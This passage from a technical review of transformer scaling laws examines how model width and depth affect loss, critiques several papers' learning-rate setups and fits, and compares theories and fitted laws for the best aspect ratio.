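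This comparison tests how well settings transfer from a shallow model, not how well each rule can perform. With a = 1/2, the best learning rate rose with depth, so tuning each shape separately might close some of the gap. DepthBench ran separate learning-rate searches for that reason. These searches require several runs per shape, and short runs can mislead. Dey's group found that loss was much more sensitive to the learning rate in 300-million-token runs than in runs at 20 tokens per parameter. The theory behind the depth rules also assumes a fixed number of tokens, whereas scaling studies train larger models on more text.

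A rule can also fail because it leaves out a detail. The a = 1/2 rule was unstable in transformers until Dey's group also rescaled the learning rates of the biases and normalisation weights. They found the problem by training models of several depths for ten steps and checking whether the vector after the last layer grew with depth. This test takes little compute, and any shape study can copy it.

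### The Gemstones rule and its unstable models

McLeish and colleagues used one formula for all 22 shapes:

learning rate = 5 / (width × √depth)

They combined the 1/m rule for width with the 1/√ℓ rule for depth and found the constant by experiment. They trained four extreme shapes (256 × 80, 768 × 3, 1,536 × 50 and 3,072 × 12) for 1,000 steps at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05. The best rates differed widely, but when they multiplied each rate by width × √depth, the four curves lined up, with a shared minimum near 5.

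The number of layer weights, 12m²ℓ, is proportional to (m√ℓ)², so this formula's learning rate depends on how many layer weights a model has but not on whether it is wide or deep. For example, all three 2-billion-parameter Gemstones have a rate of about 0.00047.

Dey's group criticise the Gemstones' setup as an incomplete version of a = 1/2. The Gemstones have the matching learning rate but no multiplier on each layer's output. Instead, the matrices that produce those outputs start with smaller weights, reduced by an amount that depends on the layer's position in the stack. By the argument above, the combined effect of training steps then still grows as √ℓ. Dey's group conclude that the deeper Gemstones were at a disadvantage. If so, the Gemstones result that deeper models did better at equal FLOPs understates the benefit of moderate depth, though the losses of the very narrow models may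 be partly due to poor settings.

The widest models were the most unstable. After about 50 billion tokens, the loss of some of them wobbled slightly, then spiked and did not recover. The learning-rate test had covered only 4.2 billion tokens, about 1% of a full run, so it could not have revealed this. McLeish's group suspected that the aspect ratios were too extreme for the scaling rules.

They restarted the affected models with a patch. For aspect ratios of about 256 or more, the patch computed the learning rate and initial weights as though the model had width/100 layers, rounded up. It treated the 12-layer model of width 3,072 as having 31 layers, which cut its learning rate by 38%. The cut was also 38% for the 7-layer model of width 1,792, and 45% for the 8-layer model of width 2,560. All 22 models then reached 350 billion tokens, but most of the patched ones diverged when trained further.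 The group suggest that the constant learning rate was a partial cause. They had borrowed their initialisation scheme from OLMo, whose developers reported that it is prone to instability late in training.

The patch leaves the widest models with a different learning-rate rule from the rest, and these models strongly influence any estimate that separates width from depth. The effect is probably small, since losses were only marginally higher when the group retrained some of the models at half the usual rate. Still, anyone fitting a law to the Gemstones should check that its conclusions hold without the three patched models.

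### Counting the compute for each shape

The estimate C ≈ 6ND of training compute is too low for narrow models because it leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. It is too high for small, shallow models because it counts the input embedding table, even though looking up a row requires no multiplication.

McLeish's group wrote a function that counts the operations step by step. Their chart of the ratio between this count and 6N has a scale from 0.8 to 1.5. The table shows the results of running their published code, with its context of 2,048 tokens, on five of the Gemstones, including the two most extreme.

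| Width × layers | Layer weights (millions) | All parameters (millions) | FLOPs per token (billions) | Ratio to 6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 × 3 | 27 | 104 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 256 × 80 | 79 | 104 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 3,072 × 12 | 1,699 | 2,008 | 11.9 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 × 27 | 1,699 | 1,905 | 12.0 | 1.05 |
| 1,536 × 50 | 1,769 | 1,924 | 12.8 | 1.11 |

The simple estimate is good enough at 2 billion parameters, where it is within about 11% for all three shapes. At 100 million, it gives the first two models the same compute per token, although the narrow one needs more than twice as many operations. If reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), a 2.2-fold error in compute corresponds to a 14% error in reducible loss, which is larger than most of the shape effects researchers are trying to measure.

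Even a detailed FLOP count depends on conventions. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so about half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary. The Gemstones code halves the FLOP count for the comparison scores but not for the weighted average that follows. Halving both would lower the ratio for the 80-layer model from 1.59 to about 1.36. A longer context raises the ratio for every shape, most for narrow ones. Studies that compare shapes by FLOPs should therefore state their counting rule and context length.

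### A test case: "The Depth Delusion"

Fahim and Karim made the strongest recent claim that transformers are too deep. They trained 30 models on SlimPajama, a large text collection. The 18 smaller models had 2 to 32 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536, and each trained on 6.4 billion tokens. The 12 larger models had about 1, 3 or 7 billion parameters and trained on up to 140 billion tokens. They concluded that adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss, even though it adds parameters.

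Their formula adds a penalty to a size term and a data term. In the notation used here, with D for tokens and ℓ for depth,

L = A/N^α + B/D^δ + (γ/m^μ) × max(0, (ℓ − ℓ_crit)/ℓ_crit)

The penalty is zero up to the critical depth ℓ_crit and then grows in proportion to the excess depth. It is smaller for wider models. The fitted values are γ = 0.18 and μ = 0.35, and the critical depth is about 2.43 ln m, where m is the width, or about 15 layers at width 512.

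Their explanation is that gradients shrink as they travel back from the last layer to the first, so the early layers of a deep model hardly learn. They measured gradients after 1,000 steps and found them weaker in early layers, especially in narrow models. But they trained with AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient size, so a weak gradient does not by itself mean a small update. Their mathematical argument also gives only an upper limit on how much gradients can grow, which does not imply that gradients shrink.

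The best evidence is at 7 billion parameters, where the 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer model's. All 30 models trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. A shared rate is reasonable for this pair under the Gemstones formula, because the two models have nearly the same number of layer weights. Under CompleteP, the narrower model would need a rate about 45% higher, along with a multiplier on each layer's output that Fahim and Karim did not use.

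The published learning-rate search covers only 16-layer models. Loss was 3.05 at the chosen rate, 3.11 at a third of it and 3.15 at double. Doubling the learning rate can therefore raise loss by 0.10 nats, nearly as much as the whole gap at 7 billion parameters. The search doesn't show whether the chosen rate was equally good for 64 layers.

Fahim and Karim also trained each model only once, with the same random seed for all, and argue that sharing the seed isolates the effect of architecture. But models of different shapes draw different initial weights even from the same seed, so a shared seed does not remove the randomness. Their standard errors of 0.006 to 0.011 nats measure the variation in loss during the last tenth of each run, not the variation between runs.

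Run-to-run variation matters most for the small models that define the critical depth. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. If single runs vary by about 0.02 nats, the difference between two runs varies by about 0.028, so the rise of 0.033 from 16 to 24 layers could easily be chance. The drop at 32 layers also contradicts the formula, which gives a penalty that keeps growing with depth.

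The fit is too loose to support the formula. The 95% interval for the size exponent α runs from −0.21 to 0.65, so it is unclear whether adding parameters lowers the size term. Collinearity is again one likely reason, since the 18 smaller models all trained on the same number of tokens, while the larger ones had more parameters and also trained on more tokens. The formula explains 92% of the variance, but most of that variance comes from model size, with losses ranging from 2.3 to 4.3 nats. Its typical error is 0.113 nats, about as large as the gap it is meant to explain.

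The fitted penalty does not reproduce that gap either. With the printed constants, the penalty is 0.026 nats for the 64-layer model and 0.006 for the 32-layer one, a difference of 0.02, while the measured gap was 0.12. The small difference in parameter count adds almost nothing. A second version of the formula, in the paper's appendix, leaves out the division by m^μ and gives a difference of about 0.31.

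The critical depth varies just as much. At width 4,096, the logarithmic rule gives about 20 layers, but a table of results gives 28, and the better 7-billion-parameter model has 32. Fahim and Karim also fitted a power law, 2.06 × m^0.44, to their gradient measurements, and it fit much better than a logarithm. The power law gives about 80 layers at width 4,096 and about 130 at GPT-3's width of 12,288, which would put GPT-3's 96 layers safely below the limit. The claim that GPT-3 is about four times too deep therefore depends on using the formula that fits worse.

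Fahim and Karim derive their advice that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth by assuming that the penalty is zero and taking exponents from Kaplan's group, so it does not follow from the experiments. Without the penalty, their predicted loss depends on width and depth only through the product m²ℓ, so all shapes with the same product have the same predicted loss. With the exponents they quote, their final equations also make both width and depth grow as C^0.28, instead of the published C^0.34 for width and C^0.12 for depth.

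The sweeps at 1 and 3 billion parameters hold up better, because each has five shapes of similar size.

| Size | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 2.839 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 2.897 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 2.553 |
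| 3 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 128 | 2.534 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 2.519 |
| 3 billion | 56 | 2,176 | 39 | 2.585 |
| 3 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 2.681 |

The width of 2,176 listed for the 56-layer model is doubtful, since it would give about 3.4 billion parameters and the paper lists 3.03 billion. A width of 2,048 would fit. This discrepancy barely affects the pattern. In both sweeps, loss is lowest at an aspect ratio between 60 and 75 and rises only slowly towards wider models. Dey's group found a best ratio of 62 at a similar size, with a different training setup. This agreement makes the location of the minimum fairly credible for standard transformers of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

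The minimum also contradicts the paper's recommendation never to exceed about 2.5 ln m layers. The best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, about twice that limit.

The steep rise on the deep side is less reliable. At 3 billion parameters, going from a ratio of 61 to 39 raised the loss by 0.066 nats, or 2.6%. Dey's μP models, which also had no correction for depth, stayed within 1% of their best loss down to a similar ratio. Fahim and Karim's fixed learning rate may explain part of the difference, but nobody can say how much without a learning-rate search at each depth. Fahim and Karim's results support choosing a moderate aspect ratio when training with a standard recipe and one learning rate, but they do not support a universal critical depth. The 0.12 nats at 7 billion parameters should not go into a shape-aware law as a measured effect of depth until someone repeats the comparison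 with separate learning rates and several seeds.

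## Why width and depth may reduce loss in different ways

A scaling law that accounts for model shape needs one formula for how loss falls as a model gets wider and another for how it falls as the model gets deeper. Few studies include models of enough different shapes to determine either formula from data alone, so researchers also draw on theories of what width and depth contribute to a network.

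The formulas determine how the best shape changes with size. Suppose the size term is p/m^a + q/ℓ^b, the sum of a width part and a depth part. At fixed 12m²ℓ, making a model 1% wider makes it about 2% shallower, so the width part falls by about a% and the depth part rises by about 2b%. At the best shape the absolute changes cancel, so the two parts stay in the same proportion at every size, and ℓ^b must grow in proportion to m^a. The table applies the same reasoning to a width part of p/m and three candidate depth parts.

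| Depth part of the loss | Best depth grows as | Effect of eight times the parameters on the best depth |
|---|---|---|
| q/ℓ | m | It doubles |
| q/ℓ³ | m^(1/3) | It rises by about 35% |
| q × e^(−kℓ) | ln m, roughly | It rises by a roughly constant number of layers |

With a width part of p/m, keeping the aspect ratio fixed while scaling up is optimal only if the depth part falls as 1/ℓ.

### The logarithmic depth threshold

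Kaplan's group found that depth made little difference at a fixed model size. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that depth helps greatly up to a threshold that grows with the logarithm of width, and that Kaplan's finding holds only beyond it, where extra layers help no more than extra width.

The proof covers a simplified transformer with attention layers but no normalisation, nonlinear activation or softmax (the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one). Each layer multiplies a query, a key and a value that all come from the layer below, so the output is a polynomial in the input whose degree triples with every layer.

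They measure capacity by separation rank, which is defined for a split of the input tokens into two halves. The rank is the smallest number of products that add up to the network's output, where each product is a function of one half multiplied by a function of the other. With a rank of 1, the network cannot model any dependency between the halves. A higher rank lets it represent more complicated dependencies.

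The threshold is at depth ℓ = log₃ m, where m is the width. Below it, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ with depth but only logarithmically with width, so a shallower network could match a deeper one only if its width grew double-exponentially with the ratio of their depths. Above it, the logarithm of the rank lies between about mℓ/2 and 2mℓ, so width and depth contribute equally. The rank is capped because a polynomial of degree 3^ℓ in m variables has at most roughly (3^ℓ)^m distinct terms, and the base-3 logarithm of that number is mℓ.

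The theorem covers what a network can represent with almost any choice of weights. It does not cover what training finds, and it gives no curve for loss. The threshold is very low, at about 7.6 layers for width 4,096 and 8.6 layers for GPT-3's width of 12,288. Nearly every modern language model is far deeper than its threshold, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that depth has no special advantage for these models.

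Levine and colleagues then trained complete transformers, including the parts that the proof had left out. The models had 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters, with a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. When they compared two depths at equal size, the deeper model had no advantage among small models but won once both were wide enough. For six pairs of neighbouring depths, they estimated the width at which the shallower model fell behind, and fitted

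ln m = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ

The fit was very close (R² = 0.998), and as in the theory, the depth a given width can support grows with ln m. But each extra layer requires three times the width in the theorem and only 5.7% more in the experiments, so doubling the width supports less than one extra layer in the theorem and about 12 in the experiments. At width 4,096, the fitted rule gives 59 layers, while Fahim and Karim's logarithmic rule gives about 20, so the logarithmic form alone is a weak guide to how deep a model should be.

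Within the range of the experiments, the fitted rule is also hard to distinguish from a constant aspect ratio, because it gives ratios between 23 and 36 for every depth from 6 to 36 layers. The two rules diverge when extrapolated to larger models. Levine and colleagues recommend 80 layers instead of 96 for a model of GPT-3's size, and 95 layers of width 30,100 for a trillion parameters, a ratio of 317. They estimate an uncertainty of about 20% in the model size that matches a depth of 100 layers. This estimate includes errors in the fitted constants but not the chance that the formula fails at sizes more than a thousand times larger than any they trained.

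Their experiments also showed that among small models, deeper ones did worse than shallower ones of the same size. They therefore treat the fitted curve as an optimal depth and not just a minimum. The theory explains why a model can be too shallow, but the claim that it can be too deep rests on the experiments alone. Training settings may account for part of the penalty for extra depth, since CompleteP roughly halved a similar penalty in experiments by Dey's group.

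### Width and interference between features

A feature is a property of the text, such as which token is present, that a model represents as a direction in its vector. A model of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it must represent far more features than that, since its vocabulary alone may have 50,000 tokens. It can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that these overlaps cause a loss proportional to 1/m.

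The 1/m is the average squared overlap of two random unit vectors in m dimensions. If we choose coordinates so that one vector is (1, 0, 0, …), their overlap, or dot product, is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, or 1/64 at width 4,096.

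An active feature also produces a false signal for every feature it overlaps with, in proportion to the overlap. If the loss grows with the square of the false signal, the loss is inversely proportional to the width m, so doubling the width halves it. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the loss used to train language models behaves the same way when overlaps are small.

Arranging the directions more carefully during training would improve little on random placement. With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between random vectors is 0.0316, and no arrangement can bring the largest overlap below 0.0313.

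To test the argument, Liu, Liu and Gore trained a small network to compress a list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. In most experiments, there were 1,000 features and m, the network's width, ranged from 10 to 100. The features appeared at different frequencies, and the researchers adjusted the training rule to control how much superposition the network used.

With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, so the loss was the total frequency of the features it ignored. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−s), the loss falls as m^(−(s−1)), so the exponent depends on the data. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the exponent followed the larger of 1 and 2(s − 1). It therefore stayed near 1 for many frequency distributions and rose only for very skewed ones. This rule is empirical, and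 nobody has derived the point where it switches.

Language models appear to be in the strong regime. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlap between rows of the output matrix averages roughly 1/m, as the theory predicts. Token frequencies have an s close to 1, well below the 1.5 at which the width exponent would start to change. The fitted width exponent for these models was 0.91 ± 0.04.

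That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because wider models in these families are usually also deeper and the fit attributes the whole effect of size to width. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that their width term includes whatever depth contributes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the argument assumes directions are spread roughly evenly over the space, and that overlaps in the output matrix do not identify what drives loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

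An exponent of 1 can also arise without superposition. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. The loss was inversely proportional to the number of neurons the network kept in use. They saw no superposition, and they found that the averaging of independent errors was not the cause either. A measured loss proportional to 1/m is therefore stronger evidence for the formula than for any one explanation of it.

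### Three accounts of depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three accounts of how a transformer uses its layers.

| Account | How the vector should change from layer to layer | Loss after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Layers build on one another | Easy tokens stop changing early, and added layers do new work | Depends on the data |
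| Layers trace a smooth path | Small, even steps in similar directions | 1/ℓ³ |
| Layers average out each other's errors | Small, even steps in unrelated directions | 1/ℓ |

If layers build on one another, early ones might handle grammar and later ones meaning or reasoning. If they follow a smooth path from input to output, each layer moves the vector a short way along it, and more layers allow smaller steps. If their outputs are effectively averaged, each layer attempts the whole transformation and makes its own error.

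The two power laws follow from how errors accumulate across layers. On a smooth path, each of the ℓ layers covers 1/ℓ of the distance in a straight line, which misses the curve by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ². Independent errors partly cancel, so ℓ of them add up to only √ℓ times one error, for a total of about ℓ^(−3/2). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this error adds about 1/ℓ³ to the loss. With averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ, so the total error is about 1/√ℓ and the added loss is about 1/ℓ.

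Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested which account fits real models by running about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia, an openly released suite of language models. They measured the angle by which each layer rotated a token's vector. In the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotated it by about 26 degrees each. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents.

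In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller turn, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If layers built on one another, the added layers would do new work instead of dividing the same change into smaller pieces, so the measurements count against that idea for most tokens and most layers. They do not rule out specialised groups of layers. When the researchers traced how the largest Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found an early group of layers that retrieved facts about the landmark and a later group that extracted the city. Adding layers could enlarge each group and still lower the loss by averaging.

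The angle between consecutive layers' changes distinguishes a smooth path from averaging. On a smooth path, these changes should point in similar directions, but in Pythia their directions were only weakly related. The researchers had no reference for how weak the relation should be, so they trained small networks in which they knew the answer.

These networks had feed-forward blocks but no attention. A 128-layer teacher network with random weights generated the targets, and students with 6 to 48 layers learned to match them. The students were as wide as the teacher, so limited width added no loss. A teacher that repeated the same weights in every layer moved its vector along a smooth path, while one with independent weights in each layer moved it along something like a random walk.

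For students of the random-walk teacher, loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ in every setting, and their layers made updates of similar size at nearly right angles to one another, much as in Pythia. For students of the smooth teacher, loss scaled at first roughly as 1/ℓ and approached 1/ℓ³ as training converged. But when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, the students learned slowly and their exponent was still near 1 at the end of training.

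The results for students of the smooth teacher show a weakness in the argument. Language models also learn peaked distributions, and they train for a limited time, so a 1/ℓ loss could come from a smooth path and unfinished training. The case for averaging therefore relies mostly on the directions of the updates. A fit to Chinchilla's data gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours 1/ℓ over 1/ℓ³ but cannot distinguish averaging from unfinished training. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

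They also argue against an exponential depth part like the one in the first table, because it would make loss deviate from a pure power law in N and the observed laws show no such deviation. This argument is less conclusive. Along the curve that Levine's group fitted, width grows as about N^0.34 near 20 layers and N^0.41 near 40. A loss of 1/m along that curve would look very much like Chinchilla's power law over the sizes anyone has measured.

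### When a task needs depth

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, instead analysed a model simple enough for them to calculate its loss. In its task, in-context regression, the model receives example inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes with every context, so the model has to work it out from the examples without changing its weights.

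The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each layer then performs one step of gradient descent on the examples, so a deeper model takes more steps towards the rule. Whether those steps are needed depends on the data:

| Inputs | Does depth help when the context is very long? |
|---|---|
| Vary equally in all directions | No, one layer is enough |
| Vary more in some directions, and the pattern is the same in every context | No, but the solution fails if the pattern changes |
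| Vary more in some directions, and the pattern rotates at random between contexts | Yes |

When the pattern is constant, the model can store a correction in its weights and solve the task in one step. When the pattern rotates, no stored correction works, so the model has to use plain gradient descent, which learns strongly varying directions quickly and weakly varying ones slowly. Depth also helps in the first two settings when contexts are short, because the examples then misrepresent how the inputs vary.

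The rotating case leads to a scaling law. When the step size is at its best, a model with ℓ layers learns the directions whose variance is above roughly 1/ℓ. Suppose the variance of the k-th strongest direction falls as k^(−ν). The model then has enough layers to learn about ℓ^(1/ν) directions, but a model of width m has room for only about m. Neither resource is wasted when the two numbers match, so depth should grow as m^ν. The full law, with t training steps and P examples per context, is

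L ≈ c_t/t^(b/(2+b)) + c_m/m^(νb) + c_ℓ/ℓ^b + c_P/P^(νb)

The exponent b describes how quickly the task's dependence on weaker directions fades. Each term is exact only in the limit where the other three resources are unlimited. The theory therefore supports separate terms for width and depth, but it does not show that adding them accurately predicts the loss of a small model.

A fixed aspect ratio is optimal only if ν = 1. If ν = 2, doubling the width quadruples the optimal number of layers. When either width or depth is held fixed, the loss eventually stops improving, however much the other grows.

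The analysis is limited because language models use softmax attention and do much more than linear regression. Bordelon and colleagues also trained softmax models and found that depth still helped, but this does not establish that the exponents carry over.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared linear and softmax attention on two tasks while varying how unevenly the inputs and the hidden rules were distributed. In the easy task, the context is long enough to contain a near copy of the new input, and the model only has to find that copy and repeat its output. Linear attention needed many layers, and its depth exponent changed with the data, in line with Bordelon's theory. Softmax attention put almost all its weight on the matching example and solved the task in one layer, so extra depth made no difference.

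In the harder task, the model had to average the outputs of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss fell towards a floor, and the gap above it shrank roughly as 1/ℓ for every data distribution tested.

The explanation is again averaging. In their softmax model, the final prediction is the mean of ℓ predictions, one from each layer. If A is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors, the squared error of the mean is exactly

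C + (A − C)/ℓ

Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between layers as 1/ℓ, but the errors that all layers share remain and set the floor. This is good evidence that softmax can remove the data's influence on the depth exponent. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Peng and colleagues built averaging into the design. Every layer reads the same unchanged context, and the model divides each layer's output by ℓ. They report similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling after relaxing some of these simplifications.

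### Whether the exponents are universal

These theories leave open whether the exponents are the same for all language models or depend on the training text. Liu and Gore argue that they are the same, borrowing from physics the idea of a universality class, in which very different systems share the same exponents. On their view, loss falls as 1/m because of superposition and as 1/ℓ because of averaging, while the data and architectural details change only the coefficients. They expect even designs such as Attention Residuals to keep these exponents and mainly change the depth coefficient.

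To predict a token with near certainty, a model has to push its scores far apart, and the gradients shrink as the scores separate. Liu and Gore also argue that this makes the training part of the loss fall as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When they let the exponent vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. With a comparable learning-rate schedule, τ grows in proportion to the number of tokens, D, so the data term should fall as D^(−1/3).

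The more common view is that power laws in loss come from power laws in data. If some patterns are much more frequent than others and a model learns the frequent ones first, the loss falls at a rate set by how quickly the frequencies decline. The ignored features in the weak superposition experiments and the slowly learned directions in Bordelon's model are both examples.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) made this view quantitative for training tokens. Correlations between tokens n places apart weaken roughly as n^(−β). Correlations measured from a sample of D tokens have random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect them only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). When a model uses the previous n tokens, its uncertainty about the next token exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks as n^(−γ). Substituting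 the maximum detectable distance for n gives a data term in the loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

Both γ and β are measurable properties of a text collection. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on both, and the measured losses were consistent with the predictions.

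Halving the data term takes 8 times as many tokens if the exponent is 1/3, about 42 times as many if it is 0.185, and about 136 times as many if it is 0.141.

Both sides expect different architectures to share exponents, but they disagree about whether the exponents change with the text. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages of training, with the exponent depending on the data early on, when a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and settling near 1/3 later, when the predictions become peaked. Chinchilla's refitted data exponent of 0.37 fits the later stage, but it comes from one text collection. Training the same models to a late stage on texts with very different values of γ and β would be a more direct test.

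Cagnetta and colleagues studied only data-limited models, so their results do not conflict with the 1/m and 1/ℓ terms. Studies of the best shape do challenge those terms. If both exponents are 1, the best depth should grow as N^(1/3). Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models in 152 shapes at twelve sizes and found that the best depth grew as N^0.46, or roughly as m^1.7.

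Their largest models had only 50 million parameters, and they used one training recipe for every shape. They also adjusted the feed-forward layers to match parameter counts, so width and depth were not the only things that changed. Dey's group tested larger models and found a trend in the other direction. The best depth rose only from 16 to 32 layers while the number of layer weights grew thirtyfold, which corresponds to about N^0.20. That estimate comes from three sizes and a coarse set of shapes. Because loss is nearly flat around the best shape, small errors in measured loss can shift the apparent best depth a lot, and neither result is precise enough to reject the 1/3 exponent.

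## Laws with separate width and depth terms

The most direct way to bring shape into Chinchilla's law is to split its size term into a part that shrinks with width and a part that shrinks with depth:

L = L₀ + c_m/m^α + c_ℓ/ℓ^β + c_D/D^γ

Here α and β are the exponents on width and depth, whereas in Chinchilla's formula they are the exponents on N and D. The coefficients c_m and c_ℓ set how much loss comes from limited width and limited depth. Researchers have fitted laws of this kind to the Gemstones, Chinchilla and Pythia models. The fits differ on the best aspect ratio and on whether it should change as models grow, which depends on a small difference between α and β.

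### The Gemstones law

McLeish and colleagues proposed such a law in February 2025, in the first version of the Gemstones preprint. It had one more term than the form above:

L = L₀ + c_m/m^α + c_ℓ/ℓ^β + A/N^δ + c_D/D^γ

Width and depth already determine N, but a separate term in N lets the effect of depth depend on width. If the law were only a sum of a width part and a depth part, doubling the number of layers would lower the loss by the same amount at every width. The term in N makes doubling the layers help a narrow model more than a wide one, because A/N^δ is larger when the model is small.

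With this term, the predicted best aspect ratio rose slowly with compute. When McLeish's group dropped the term and refitted, the predicted best ratio fell towards zero as compute grew, so the largest models would have been extremely narrow and deep. That prediction conflicts with the group's own measurements, in which the Gemstones that wasted the most compute had ratios below 4.

At fixed N, the N term has the same value for every shape, so only the width and depth terms determine which shape is best. The N term still affects the other fitted constants, because it absorbs some of the general decline of loss with size. If adding or removing one term reverses the trend in the best ratio, the data do not determine the width and depth exponents well, even though the 22 Gemstones vary in shape far more than other suites do.

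The width-depth law appears only in the first version of the preprint. McLeish and colleagues removed it in their September 2025 revision and fitted laws in N and D instead.

### Fitting Chinchilla's models with free exponents

Liu and colleagues, who also measured how Pythia's layers rotate a token's vector, next tried the three-part law at the start of this section, without a term in N. They used the Chinchilla losses that Epoch AI had recovered from the published chart and each model's width and depth from DeepMind's paper. They fitted all seven constants at once by minimising the squared error in the logarithm of the loss.

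| Exponent | Fitted value | Value from theory |
|---|---|---|
| Width (α) | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Depth (β) | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| Tokens (γ) | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |

The average error was 0.4% of the loss, or about 0.01 nats. That is about how precisely Epoch AI could read the losses off the chart, so no formula could fit these points much better. Laws in N and D also fit Chinchilla's models well, so the small error does not show that the law needs separate width and depth terms.

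Before fitting, the group discarded the 40 points with the highest losses, which left 203. Most of the discarded points came from models with little training, and including more of them made the power law in D fit less well. The group tried discarding different numbers of points and chose 40 because the standard error of β was lowest around there. Discarding more left the exponents about the same but less certain.

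In ten random splits, the group fitted 80% of the points and predicted the rest with an error of 0.40%. But each Chinchilla model appears in the data several times with different amounts of training, so a random split usually leaves the same shapes on both sides. The check therefore tests interpolation between known models rather than prediction of a new shape.

The other check was a bootstrap, which refitted the law to 200 random resamples of the same points. It gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, against 1.2 ± 0.3 in the main fit. Resampling should not make an estimate fifteen times more precise, so the error of 0.3 is safer to use. One possible cause is that the optimiser hardly moved along a direction in which many combinations of constants fit equally well, as happened in DeepMind's original fit.

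Liu and colleagues also tried replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2, because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest and the averaging argument should not apply to them. The depth exponent moved to 1.1 ± 0.2, closer to the predicted value of 1. The change is well within the error, so it only mildly supports the explanation.

### Fixing the exponents at 1, 1 and 1/3

In June 2026, Liu and Gore went further and set the exponents to their theoretical values:

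L = L₀ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3)

This leaves four constants to estimate from the data, which makes the fit much more stable. The result also assumes the theory is correct, so the standard errors no longer include uncertainty about the exponents.

They fitted the law to the Chinchilla and Pythia models. For Chinchilla, they removed the 10 points with the fewest training tokens, leaving 235. As a check, they let the exponents vary on those 235 points and got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for tokens. The token exponent is higher than the 0.30 ± 0.01 in the earlier fit to the same source by several times the stated errors. The choice of which undertrained models to remove therefore matters more than those errors suggest.

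| Quantity | Chinchilla models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Width coefficient c_m | 381 ± 8 | 539 ± 52 |
| Depth coefficient c_ℓ | 2.98 ± 0.21 | 7.26 ± 1.11 |
| Token coefficient c_D | 1,084 ± 11 | 2,178 ± 421 |
| Best aspect ratio | 64 ± 6 | 37 ± 7 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 36 ± 2 | 60 ± 38 |

The Pythia column is based on much less data. All eight Pythia models trained for the same 143,000 steps, so Liu and Gore first fitted each model's loss during training and extrapolated to unlimited training. They then excluded the two smallest models and fitted L₀, c_m and c_ℓ to the other six extrapolated losses. With three constants fitted to only six values, even a wrong formula could fit them well.

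The six models also provide little evidence about the effect of depth on its own. Only a few of them differ in just width or just depth. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion models both have a width of 2,048, with 16 and 24 layers, and the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models both have 32 layers. The aspect ratios of the six models run from about 43 to 142, so the fitted optimum of 37 lies outside the range of the data. Liu and Gore acknowledge that Pythia supports the width and depth terms less conclusively than the training term.

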